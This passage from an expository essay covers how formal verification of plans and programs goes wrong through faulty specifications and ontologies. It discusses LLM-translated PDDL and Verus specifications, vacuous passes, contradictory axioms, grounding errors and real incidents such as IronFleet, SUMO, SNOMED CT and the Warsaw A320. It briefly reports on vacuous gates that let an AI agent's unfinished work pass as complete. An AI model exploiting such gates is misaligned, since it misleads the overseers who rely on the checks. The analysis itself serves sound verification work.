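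In one version of the revision, the model also received feedback on whether its plan had worked in the reference files, which a real user would not have. But in the logistics domain, feedback on syntax errors alone did just as well. Another experiment forced an older model's output to follow the PDDL grammar. This removed every syntax error, but 98% of the files still had the wrong meaning.

A behavioural test is easier to set up than an equivalence check, but a wrong file can pass it by luck. If a translator leaves out the rule about acids and bases, the planner may return either plan P or plan Q, since both clear the dock in two moves. If it returns P, which is also valid under the correct rule, no one notices the omission. Testing many plans from each file would make this less likely.

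### The preconditions nobody mentions

The domain file matters more for verification than the problem file, because it contains the axioms about what actions do, and it is also harder to write. *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu), another paper from an ICAPS 2026 workshop, compared three ways of generating domain files for about 100 domains. The first method wrote the whole file at once, the second wrote one action at a time, and the third wrote each action's parameters, preconditions and effects separately. The nine models tested, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are all from 2025 or earlier.

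After up to three corrections, 87% to 93% of the files parsed, depending on the method. The average F1 score, measured against the conditions in the reference files, was 57% to 64% for preconditions and 61% to 70% for effects. Files that didn't parse seem to count as zero, but the score for preconditions would still be below 70% without them.

Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that descriptions tend to state effects explicitly and leave preconditions implicit. "Move the container into the cabinet" specifies where the container ends up, but omits that the cabinet has to be unlocked and have room inside. A human reader infers these preconditions from experience. If the translator doesn't add them, the validator accepts moves that no worker can make.

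More rounds of correction don't solve this. Error messages helped the models repair syntax and undeclared names, but mismatched types often persisted. The files also got worse when the limit on corrections was higher. A missing precondition produces no error message.

### A specification that accepts wrong answers

The most thorough test of translated specifications so far concerns programs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, May 2026) uses 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. For each problem, a language model had to write one formula for which inputs are valid and another for which outputs are correct. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, could then use these formulas to prove programs correct.

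Agarwal and colleagues made the formulas executable and ran them on known cases. Many of the cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break each other's programs. When a hack succeeds, the broken program's output is a realistic wrong answer.

| Kind of case | Average number per problem | What a faithful formula does |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | 80 | accepts |
| Invalid input | 21 | rejects |
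| Correct output | 78 | accepts |
| Wrong output | 55 | rejects |

A specification counted as correct only if it gave the right verdict on every case. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct specifications for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their formulas did not compile. Newer models have since replaced most of these and would probably score higher.

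GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should in 76.6% of the problems. In nearly a fifth of all problems, their only fault was that they also accepted something wrong. When a specification failed, the model could usually still solve the problem in ordinary Python. Agarwal and colleagues could test its code on 187 of these problems, and it solved 153.

One of those problems is to pair up all the whole numbers in a range so that no pair has a common divisor greater than 1. For the numbers from 3 to 6, the pairs (3,4) and (5,6) are a correct answer. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a formula that forbids only pairs in which both numbers are even, so it also accepts (3,6) and (4,5), although 3 divides both 3 and 6. With this specification, Verus could certify a program that gives wrong answers.

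Asking a language model to review the specifications only partly helped. When judging its own work, GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications that compiled (25.7%) and rejected 26 of 336 good ones.

Much of this carries over to plans. The goal and the safety rule correspond to the formula for correct outputs, and the constraints on valid instances in Stein and colleagues' proofs correspond to the formula for valid inputs. A team can also copy the test design by keeping a collection of good and bad plans, like the five runs with the gloves, and testing every new formula on all of them. The collection needs bad plans because a rule that accepts everything would pass a test made only of good ones.

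But a storeroom has no rivals looking for loopholes, so somebody has to invent the bad plans and will miss some. The contest problems are also easier because the 3 and the 6 in the formula are the same numbers that the program handles, whereas c1 has to stand for a particular container on a particular dock. Running formulas on test cases can't check whether c1 refers to the right container.

### Translating the same text several times

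Bayless and colleagues published a method in 2025 that uses a language model to translate a written policy into formulas for an SMT solver. Where a mistake would have serious consequences, the system makes translation more reliable by translating the same text several times and comparing the results. According to *VERAFI* (2025), each rule has a version in ordinary language beside the formal one, so people can compare the two. Amazon offers the method to customers as "Automated Reasoning checks" in Bedrock, its service for running AI models.

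Two formulas are equivalent if there is no situation in which one is true and the other false, and a solver can search for such a situation. Comparing their wording would be useless, because the same rule can be written in many ways. For the two glove formulas, the solver might return the run in which the worker takes her gloves off again before she opens the cabinet. The system can then reject the translation or ask a person about that case, which is much easier for a safety officer to judge than a line of temporal logic.

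Disagreement can also reveal a fault in the original text. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, used differences between repeated translations to find ambiguous safety requirements for dialysis machines. "Before" in the glove rule is the kind of ambiguous word this method would find.

Agreement among translators is weaker evidence. If three translators made mistakes independently, they would seldom all be wrong, and even less often wrong in the same way. But repeated runs of one language model are not independent. Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex three times on all 581 problems, and it failed on 42% to 44% of them each time. If the failures were independent, it would have failed all three times on about 8% of the problems, but it did so on 24%. Comparing the three specifications would catch some of these cases, because failed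 specifications can differ, but not the ones where the model misreads the text in the same way each time. Using models from different companies should help, though they learn from much of the same text.

Agreement between translations also can't reveal what the text leaves out. If the officer never mentions that the gloves must resist acid, every faithful translation will accept cotton ones. The translations may also share a vocabulary that can't express the requirement. If they all have to use a predicate *wearing* that doesn't distinguish one kind of glove from another, they will agree with each other but omit acid resistance, even when the text mentions it.

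## How an ontology can be wrong while every check passes

If the predicate *wearing* covers cotton gloves as well as acid-proof ones, a checker that accepts a plan that has a worker handle acid in cotton gloves is working correctly. The fault is in the ontology, so a better checker won't fix it. A domain model can also have other faults, many involving only one line, such as a missing fact, precondition or object, a false axiom, or a term that no longer matches anything in the workplace.

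### One line at a time

Each row of the table starts from an accurate model of some storeroom, makes one change, and gives the result before and after. In the second row, cabinet k2 is locked, and the accurate version of move has the extra precondition that the destination is not locked. In the last row, a third container, c3, holds a base and is already in k1.

| Error | Change to the model | Task | Before | After |
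|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing classification | Delete acid(c1) | Check plan Q | reject | accept |
| Missing precondition | Delete "destination not locked" | Check plan P | reject | accept |
| Wrong effect | move no longer deletes the old location | Check plan P | accept | reject |
| Wrong effect | move no longer adds the new location | Check plan Q | reject | accept |
| Missing object | Leave out cabinet k2 | Find a plan that keeps the rule | plan P | no plan exists |
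| Missing object | Leave out container c3 | Check plan P | reject | accept |

If move doesn't delete the old location, both containers are still at the dock in the model after plan P has carried them away, so no plan can reach the goal. The same fault also allows impossible steps, because the precondition of move(c1,dock,k2) still holds after move(c1,dock,k1), and a plan can put c1 in both cabinets. If move doesn't add the new location, both cabinets stay empty in the model after the containers leave the dock, so the rule holds in the model whatever the worker puts in the real cabinets.

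Without k2, the solver correctly proves that no plan exists, as it did when the storeroom had only one cabinet. But here the real storeroom has two cabinets, and plan P would have worked.

Two of the six changes block a good plan, and the other four let a bad one through. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark that tests how well language models describe actions in PDDL, likewise distinguishes missing conditions from additional ones, which can prevent valid actions. Somebody usually notices a blocked plan because the work stops, whereas an accepted plan gives nobody a reason to look. But blocking is not always safer. If c1 is leaking and the worker needs a plan for carrying it outside, wrongly concluding that no plan exists means c1 stays in the room and keeps leaking.

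*Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (2024) describes a pouring action with no precondition that the target can hold liquid, so the planner may pour milk onto a sandwich. Adding that precondition requires a property such as "is a liquid container", which the ontology may also lack.

Successful runs are weak evidence that the ontology is right. In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini wrote planning models for a simulated household. Its errors included omitting the condition that the robot must be holding an object to put it somewhere, and sometimes losing a room by overwriting the problem file instead of adding to it. Some runs succeeded despite wrong action definitions because nothing in those runs exposed the errors. In the storeroom, the missing precondition about locks can go unnoticed for years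 if nobody locks a cabinet.

Errors can even compensate for each other. *Embodied Agent Interface* gives an example with three actions: plugging in a device, walking towards it and switching it on. A planner finds a plan that works with GPT-4o's definitions of all three, and also with the reference definitions. But when it uses GPT-4o's definition of plugging in and the reference definitions of the other two, its plan fails. An engineer who corrects one definition at a time may therefore break a model that used to work.

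### The unlabelled bottle

Suppose the label has fallen off a bottle of acid, and a clerk enters the bottle as container c4 without classifying it. Under the closed-world assumption, the missing facts acid(c4) and base(c4) both count as false. In the model, c4 may therefore stand in any cabinet next to anything, so the rule restricts this unidentified bottle less than one known to hold acid.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, argue against checking robots' plans with PDDL because a closed-world system treats missing facts as false. If a sensor fails to report that a liquid is flammable, the system treats the liquid as non-flammable. Their own system, VIRF, checks a language model's plans against an ontology of household hazards under the open-world assumption, so it can return "unknown" and ask the user when it lacks a fact it needs.

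Whether the open-world assumption gives this protection depends on what the checker tries to prove. If the checker must prove that the plan is safe, a missing classification blocks the plan, but if it must prove that the plan is dangerous, the missing classification prevents that proof and the plan passes, just as it would in a closed world. VIRF's ontology defines unsafe states, and the verifier tests whether an action leads to one, so missing knowledge needs its own rule. One rule classifies a running microwave as unsafe if it contains an object whose material the scene description lists as "UnknownMaterial". Wu and colleagues concede that, without a suitable axiom, an open-world system would not infer that a cat doesn't belong in a microwave.

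Neither assumption helps with a bottle that is missing from the list. VIRF's camera system described test scenes with 76.3% accuracy, and Wu and colleagues warn that overlooking a chemical bottle would prevent the verifier from detecting the hazard. In their main test, VIRF let no hazardous action through, but it worked from scene descriptions that a person had corrected, so this result covers the reasoning but not the camera system.

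### A rule with nothing to check

Deleting acid(c1) lets every plan pass the safety check, including plan Q. In the accurate model, two of the nine possible arrangements break the rule because they put both containers in the same cabinet. Without acid(c1), none of the nine breaks it, because the rule concerns pairs of an acid and a base and the model contains no acid. This is a vacuous pass, meaning that the check succeeds only because the situation it concerns never arises in the model.

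*Bounded Loops* (2026) examines the automatic tests, or "gates", that decide whether an AI agent has finished its work. It calls a gate vacuous if it passes when the things it should check are absent or empty. For example, a test that every citation in a document is correct passes a document with no citations. The paper reports 47 vacuous gates in one catalogue and 14 more in its own test suite. Reviewers tend to miss them because each assertion is true when read alone. Daily use doesn't expose them either, because the fault makes the system look better than it is.

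A vacuous pass isn't always a mistake. If the storeroom really contains no acid, every plan keeps the rule. A program can report that the model contains no acid, but somebody has to look at the shelves to find out whether the storeroom contains any.

### Contradictions prove everything

Suppose the domain model includes an axiom that no container is in two places at once. An author who wants everything put away adds "every container is in a cabinet", but enters it as an axiom instead of as part of the goal. At the start, c1 is at the dock, which is not a cabinet. A theorem prover can now reason as follows:

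1. c1 is in a cabinet, by the new axiom.
2. c1 is not in a cabinet, because it is at the dock and can't be in two places.
3. Either c1 is in a cabinet or plan Q keeps the rule. This follows from step 1, since an "or" statement is true if one of its parts is.
4. Plan Q keeps the rule, because step 2 rules out the other part of step 3.

Steps 3 and 4 work equally well with "plan Q breaks the rule" or any other statement. Logicians call this the principle of explosion.

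Contradictory axioms don't affect a validator that only replays plans, because it looks facts up in a list and doesn't derive them from axioms. They do affect theorem provers and SMT solvers. With a solver, as in the faulty code that Jha and colleagues printed, the effect depends on what the solver is searching for. A search for a plan returns "no plan exists", which somebody will probably query, but a search for a violation returns "no violation", which looks like a successful check.

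A contradiction in the goal or the rule does less harm than one in the axioms. In the formula D, π ⊢ G ∧ N, a contradiction on the left makes everything provable. If the left side is consistent, a contradiction on the right makes the proof impossible, so the check visibly fails. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build verified software, has a procedure for reporting specifications that programs can satisfy one at a time but not all together. Such errors can survive type-checking, builds and review by the benchmark's curators, and may become apparent only when an agent attempts a proof.

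Contradictory assumptions can be as obvious as x < 0 and x > 0, an example from *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), or well hidden. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) had AI agents translate part of a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry lists the zeros of a Fresnel integral (a function used in optics) in one quadrant of the complex plane, ordered by increasing distance from the origin. The translation instead assumed a sequence that contains all of these zeros and has increasing real parts. No such sequence exists, because the zeros' real parts get arbitrarily close to 0, so whichever zero comes first, another has a smaller real part.

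The theorem's assumptions contradict each other, so any conclusion follows from them, and Lean accepted a proof. The language models that compared the translation with the source approved it, as did every other method in the comparison except a test for vacuous proofs. Each assumption looks reasonable on its own, and a reader can see the conflict only by knowing a fact about the zeros that the theorem doesn't state.

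### Is a cancelled flight a flight?

An ontology can be free of contradictions and still use concepts that don't fit the world. Jackson gives the example of the seemingly obvious term "flight" in a system for managing airline services. It is hard to say whether a cancelled flight is a flight, whether one flight can consist of two legs with different planes, or whether two planes can fly the same busy shuttle flight at the same time. Jackson therefore advises against using "flight" as a ground term, a term that ties the description directly to the world.

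He would start from things that people can recognise reliably, such as planes, take-offs and landings. The engineer writes a "designation" for each of these, which pairs a formal term with a recognition rule in ordinary language. The engineer then defines other terms formally, such as a "trip", which is a take-off together with the next landing of the same plane. A cancelled flight involves no trip under this definition, so the engineer doesn't have to decide whether it was a flight.

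The difficulty returns when a written policy uses the everyday word. Soteria's airline rules let an agent cancel a reservation only if a tool has confirmed that none of the flights has departed. Suppose a plane takes off, develops a fault and lands again at the same airport. It has made a trip in Jackson's sense, although the passengers are back where they started. The tool has to return true or false, and Soteria's proof holds for either answer but doesn't establish which is right.

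The storeroom's "acid" needs a recognition rule too. If the rule is that the label must include the word "acid", it misses a drain cleaner that contains sulphuric acid but is labelled only with a brand name. If the rule is a pH below 7, it includes orange juice. Jackson accepts that no recognition rule is perfect. "b is a bird" may be good enough for a children's zoo but not for the study of evolution. But a claim that a system meets its requirements can't be more accurate than the recognition rules it depends on.

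Missing designations also make false axioms harder to spot. Readers who don't know exactly what a term means work it out from the statements that use it. Jackson observes that when a statement seems false, they adjust their idea of the term instead of questioning the statement. A reviewer who reads that a closed cabinet keeps its fumes in may decide that "closed" must mean airtight, and approve the axiom. But if the sensor that sets "closed" only detects whether the door is shut, the axiom is false.

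### Terms that lose their grip

A formal term's grounding is its link to the things or sensor readings it should refer to. This link can be faulty from the start. For example, in Jackson's account, the valve indicator at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant showed only whether the valve's electromagnet had current.

It can also go out of date. Jackson distinguishes the stock a warehouse should contain, which a clerk can calculate from recorded deliveries and withdrawals, from the stock somebody would count on the shelves. Assuming that the two are equal is a claim about the world, and a theft makes it false. Similarly, a validator replaying a plan calculates every state after the first. After the first step of plan P, the model contains at(c1,k1) because move adds it, not because anybody has checked. If a colleague then takes c1 out of the cabinet to fill a flask, the model still contains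 at(c1,k1), although it is no longer true.

Some grounding errors are harmless. If somebody swaps the labels of c1 and c2, plan P still keeps the acid and the base apart. Other errors matter only later. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that carry out long sequences of physical tasks, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) note that an early grounding error can go unnoticed until it causes a failure when the robot handles another object. By then, several steps may have gone exactly as the model predicted.

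### The list of preconditions has no end

An engineer can repair the model of the locked cabinet by adding a precondition. But the cabinet may also be full, its door may jam, or the shelf may be too weak for the container, and however many conditions the engineer adds, someone can think of another. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem in his 1980 paper *Circumscription*. His example was crossing a river in a rowing boat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other.

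This argument rests on experience rather than proof, and in some environments engineers can complete the list. The programmers of a booking system decide exactly when it accepts a cancellation. Jackson makes a similar point about computers, whose builders have taken care that people can rely on the formal description in the manual. People have no comparable description of cabinets or boats. Lifschitz's theorem, which links an accepted plan to success in the world, assumes that an action can take place whenever its precondition holds. For physical actions, this assumption will always have exceptions that nobody has listed.

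McCarthy proposed writing that an action succeeds unless something prevents it, listing the known obstacles, and then assuming that there are no others. He called this last assumption circumscription. For moving a block, his obstacles include another block on top and too much weight. To show why people need circumscription, he imagines giving a man the puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. The man suggests walking to a bridge upstream, since nobody has told him that there isn't one. When he hears the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak. Circumscription rules out both the bridge and the leak because nothing in the puzzle implies them. People can rely on that conclusion in a puzzle, but McCarthy writes that they should treat it as a hypothesis at a real river.

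Unlike ordinary proof, circumscription reaches conclusions that new information can overturn. Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of axioms also follows from any larger set. Suppose a theorem prover has shown that plan P clears the dock, and an engineer then adds axioms stating that k2 is locked and that nothing can enter a locked cabinet. The old proof is still valid because its premises remain, but the enlarged set contradicts itself. The axiom about move implies that c2 arrives in k2, while the new axioms imply that it can't. To correct the model, the engineer also has to weaken the axiom about move.

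Reasoning under the closed-world assumption is non-monotonic, meaning that adding a fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, restoring acid(c1) to the starting state changes the verdict on plan Q from "accept" to "reject". But someone has to enter the corrected fact and rerun the check.

### The gun that unloads itself

A related difficulty concerns what stays the same when something happens. PDDL settles this with the STRIPS assumption, that an action changes only what its effects mention. Some researchers wanted a more general principle: facts normally persist, and as few changes as possible are abnormal. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this principle on four simple axioms:

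1. At the start, a certain person is alive.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting kills the person, and this counts as an abnormal change to the fact "alive".
4. Every fact persists through every event unless the change is abnormal.

Somebody loads the gun, waits and then shoots. The axioms allow two histories:

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
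| Intended history | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead |
| Unintended history | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded | alive |

Each history contains one abnormal change. In the first, shooting ends the fact "alive". In the second, waiting ends the fact "loaded", so the shot does no harm. The principle rejects a history only if another history's abnormal changes are a proper subset of its own, so it keeps both. The axioms therefore don't entail that the person is dead, because only what holds in both histories follows from them. Researchers call this the Yale shooting problem, after the university where Hanks and McDermott worked.

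The storeroom has a similar problem if its axioms take the same form and one of them states that putting a base in a cabinet that contains an acid damages the cabinet. The worker puts the acid in k1, takes a break, and then puts the base in k1. In the unintended history, the acid vanishes from k1 during the break and the cabinet stays intact, so a checker that looks for a proof of damage will find none.

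Each of these axioms is sensible, and they don't contradict each other, so reading them line by line doesn't reveal the fault. Hanks and McDermott recognised it because they already knew what the answer should be.

Later work removed the unintended history in several ways. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring histories in which abnormal changes come as late as possible. Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989), argued that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about. Hanks and McDermott had objected that, under the early proposals, an author has to know which conclusions are right before choosing the principle that produces them.

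PDDL avoids the problem because a validator calculates each state from the one before, and a "wait" action without effects changes nothing. This convention can be too rigid. Hanks and McDermott remark that if years pass between the waiting and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded, but in PDDL it stays loaded until an action unloads it.

### What a program can find without visiting the storeroom

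A program that reads only the domain model can compare the model's parts with each other. It can find undeclared predicates, an action whose precondition never holds, or a rule about acids in a model that has none. In a small finite model like the storeroom's, it can also find every contradiction. If somebody specifies what should be impossible, it can find an unintended interpretation, such as one with a container in two cabinets.

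A program that reads only the ontology file can't detect that acid(c1) is missing. Suppose two storerooms differ only in container c1, which holds acid in one and water in the other. If a clerk leaves c1 unclassified in both, the two files are identical, so the program must give the same verdict on plan Q for both, although the plan is dangerous in the first storeroom and harmless in the second. The same argument applies to a lock or a second cabinet that nobody has recorded.

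A false mathematical statement is easier to expose than a false statement about the storeroom, because it conflicts with the rest of mathematics. Mei and Douglas found one in a dataset of graduate-level problems. For one simple function, it implies that some constant C satisfies |z| ≤ C|z|² for every small z. Dividing by |z|² gives C ≥ 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches 0, so no such C exists. The Lean version faithfully translated the false statement, and only a check that calculated with particular numbers exposed the error. In the storeroom model, either "k2 is locked" or "k2 is not locked" would be consistent with everything else.

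Even in mathematics, a translated statement can be true and consistent but still be about the wrong thing. In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Lean statements by dropping assumptions, searching for counterexamples and looking for contradictions. Of the statements these tests flagged as unfaithful, 88% to 96% were. Che and colleagues leave a human reviewer to judge whether a statement is about the right thing.

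*UniDomain* (2025) gives rough evidence of the same division in robotics. It describes a system that learns PDDL domains from demonstrations of robot tasks. Of the domains that failed at first, 48% had syntax errors, 39% lacked a critical action and 35% had contradictory preconditions and effects. A loop of automatic tests and corrections repaired all of them. When planning with the finished domains failed, the cause was a mislocated or misclassified object in 53.4% of cases, missing actions or predicates in 33.3% and a misread goal in 13.3%. These percentages would fit a sample of only about 15 failures. Still, no test of the domain file could have detected a misclassified object.

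A program can use outside evidence once someone has recorded it. If the delivery note lists c1 as acid and the stock file lists it as neutral, the program can report the conflict. When Wu and colleagues tested VIRF with objects that were both plastic and metal, or liquids of unknown type, it stopped and asked a question every time. Nothing would have prompted it to ask about a bottle of acid that every record listed as water.

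## Specification errors that passed, and what they did

Errors like the mislabelled bottle have also got past checks in real systems. In some documented cases, a program checked a proof and the result was still wrong. In others, nobody had proved anything, and a machine did what its designers specified in a situation they had not foreseen. Only the cases with a proof can show what formal checking misses, so counting the two kinds together would be misleading.

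### Verified servers that crashed

When several computers keep copies of the same data, they need a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages so that the copies agree even if one computer crashes. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems of this kind, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which had machine-checked proofs of correctness. They read the code and disturbed the servers with duplicated network packets, half-finished disk writes and spurious system errors. They found 16 bugs:

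| Part of the system | Bugs | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols, which the proofs cover | 0 | |
| Shim layer, the code between the proved part and the network or disk | 11 | Server crashes, loses data or gives wrong answers |
| Specifications | 2 | A faulty program could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool reports success without a proof |

In Jackson's formula, E, S ⊢ R, the shim-layer bugs made E false. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its shim layer sent updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi's shim layer deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. It also separated commands with line breaks but let clients put line breaks inside a command. A single request could therefore contain a second one, after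 which the server gave wrong answers to later requests.

IronFleet's server recognised when a client had sent the same request twice and carried it out only once, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. On that server, a repeated request for a bank transfer could have sent the money twice. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't cover repeated requests. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

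The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and anyone who sees the post should also see the photo. The line that should have checked for the photo checked for the post again, at a point where the post was certain to be there, so the check could never fail.

The most alarming fault was in the verification tools. IronFleet came with a copy of the solver Z3 that could not start because its package included incompatible libraries. IronFleet's verifier, Dafny, reported the crash in its second message, but the script that read Dafny's output stopped after the first, which listed no errors. The script therefore passed every program, including those with plainly false assertions. The developers have since fixed this.

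Fonseca and colleagues looked for protocol bugs in verified systems for more than eight months without finding any. Users of four unverified systems reported 12 in one year. The unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the proofs worked where they applied.

### A dog, a thunderstorm and the union of two classes

The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO) is an attempt to write down general knowledge about the world in logic. It has about 20,000 concepts and 80,000 hand-written statements (Pease and Schulz, *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory*), which makes it too large for the programs that can prove a set of axioms consistent. Theorem provers can still look for contradictions, and Voronkov (2006) used one called Vampire to analyse inconsistencies in SUMO.

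*Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases* (Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues, 2017) reports a search for contradictions in a version of the knowledge base with 55,588 formulas. People had believed the knowledge base was consistent until a competition between theorem provers showed otherwise, and its maintainers had corrected it several times since. The new search picked a term, collected axioms connected with it, and gave a prover three seconds to derive a contradiction. Of 48,600 such subsets, 653 were contradictory, and all 653 involved the same axiom, a faulty definition of the union of two classes.

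Schulz and colleagues blame a mix-up between two similar predicates, "instance" and "member". The printed axiom has another flaw that is easier to follow. Under this axiom, U is the union of classes A and B exactly when a condition beginning "if A, B and U are all classes" holds. When U isn't a class, the condition holds automatically, so a dog is the union of A and B, and so is a thunderstorm. Since two classes have only one union, the dog and the thunderstorm are the same thing, which contradicts any axiom that keeps animals and weather apart. Replacing the predicate would not fix this flaw, but removing the whole axiom did, and the search then found no more contradictions. This does not prove consistency, because the prover had run out of time on about 85% of the subsets.

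The same method found two contradictions in part of OpenCyc, another collection of everyday knowledge, but none in Mizar, a library of formal mathematics with 146,700 formulas in the version tested. This is unsurprising, since most statements in a mathematical library need a proof before they go in, whereas an ontology's author can add statements without proving them.

A later search of SUMO found an axiom stating that everything located in an air stream is a gas, which implies that a bird flying through the wind is a gas. Its author had meant that every *part* of an air stream is a gas. Pease and Schulz needed 45,387 subsets and more than a day of computing to expose the error, and deriving the contradiction took 120 steps, some of which involved the United Nations and cyclones in the Southern Ocean.

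SUMO's maintainers find a few contradictions like this each year. They point out that people used the ontology productively before these were found, because a proof depends only on the axioms that appear in it. A proof about carpentry is unlikely to need the axiom about air streams.

### Losing a finger and losing a hand

SNOMED CT is a medical ontology that supplies standard terms for patient records. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, showed that its January 2005 release classified every amputation of a finger as an amputation of a hand. In a simplified version, the reasoning goes as follows:

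1. An amputation of a finger is an amputation whose site is a "finger structure", meaning a finger or part of one.
2. Every finger structure is a part of a hand.
3. Every part of a hand is a "hand structure", meaning a hand or part of one.
4. An amputation of a hand is an amputation whose site is a hand structure.

The definitions therefore imply that anyone who has had a finger amputated has had a hand amputated. They follow this pattern because it works for injuries, where the same four steps lead to the correct conclusion that a finger injury is a hand injury. For amputations, the definitions should have referred to the whole finger and the whole hand.

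A search for contradictions could not have found this error, because the logic behind SNOMED CT has no way to express "not", so its axioms can't contradict each other. Somebody had to notice that the conclusion was absurd. A program then identified six responsible axioms among 379,704. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn don't report that the error harmed a patient, but a search for records of people who had lost a hand would also have returned people who had lost a finger.

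The classification may still be in place. Find-A-Code's *Amputation of finger of left hand 724377000*, a listing for a term introduced in 2017, still shows the term under "Partial amputation of hand", which is under "Amputation of hand". This is an error if "amputation of hand" means removing the whole hand, but not if it means removing any part of it. A doctor may well understand the phrase differently from how the database uses it.

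### The easier of two problems

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 on a website that collects his problems. It concerns sets of whole numbers, called bases, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases in such a set, with each power of each base used at most once.

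The difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does, the proof is short. For any power x on the list and each base d, the powers of d below x, starting with 1, add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, these sums total at least x − 1. Each power is therefore at most one more than the sum of all the smaller ones, so by Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of powers on the list.

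The version in the original 1996 paper excludes 1 and can also exclude any number of other small powers. It also requires that the bases have no common divisor greater than 1, because if every base were even, no sum could be odd. Without the excluded powers, the sums in the short proof are slightly too small, so the argument fails.

Harmonic's AI, Aristotle, proved the easier version of Erdős problem 124. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explains that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) is a discussion among users of the theorem prover Lean. In it, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, agreed that the proof was correct and that the formal statement matched a question Erdős had asked in two problem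 collections from 1997. He thought Erdős might have meant the harder question and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation.

The proof was correct, and so was the translation of Erdős's 1997 text, except for an unintended extra assumption that Aristotle's proof did not use. The weakness was in the text itself. The formal statement of problem 124 came from a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026). The collection's maintainers distinguish mistranslations of a clear text from cases where the text itself is incomplete or differs from what was intended. They have corrected 291 statements so far, at least 83% of them for translation errors.

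A statement that is too weak is harder to notice than a false one. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports on AI agents that formalised part of statistical learning theory. Three false statements survived several rounds of the agents' own review. The agents could not prove them, and kept proposing more drastic rewrites of the proof until a person found counterexamples. The repeated failures were a warning that an overly weak statement would not have given.

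### The moon over Thule

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes a false alarm from a system that had not been proved correct. On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back to Earth. The officials who conferred about the alarm doubted it because international tension was fairly low, the system was new and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. They launched no counter-attack.

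The false axiom was roughly that whatever returns such an echo is a missile:

echo(x) → missile(x)

Smith argues from this case that a proof of the program would not have prevented the alarm. Information that the system didn't have, such as where Khrushchev was, prevented a disaster. Smith also describes how an operator loaded a training tape with a simulated Soviet attack onto a computer that then happened to take over from the main one. For some tense moments, people took the simulation for real data. The false axiom in that case was that whatever reaches the warning computer comes from the sensors.

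### When has an aircraft landed?

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. An airliner slows down after landing by raising spoilers, which are wing panels that press it onto its wheels, and by using reversers to direct part of its engine thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in flight, so the A320's control system allowed the reversers only if both main landing legs were compressed. It allowed the spoilers only if both legs were compressed or the wheels were spinning fast.

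The crew expected a crosswind and had banked slightly into it, so the aircraft touched down on its right leg. The wheels slid over the water and did not spin up. The spoilers and reversers did not work until the left leg touched down about nine seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, and two people died.

For the spoilers, the control system in effect used this definition:

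on-ground ↔ (both legs compressed ∨ wheels spinning fast)

The double arrow claims both that an aircraft that meets the condition is on the ground and that every aircraft on the ground meets the condition. The first claim protects against opening the spoilers in the air. The second is the false axiom. A looser condition would have made the second claim true more often, but the first less certain. The Polish investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions after a wind shear warning, and added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of its brakes.

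### A pedestrian away from the crossing

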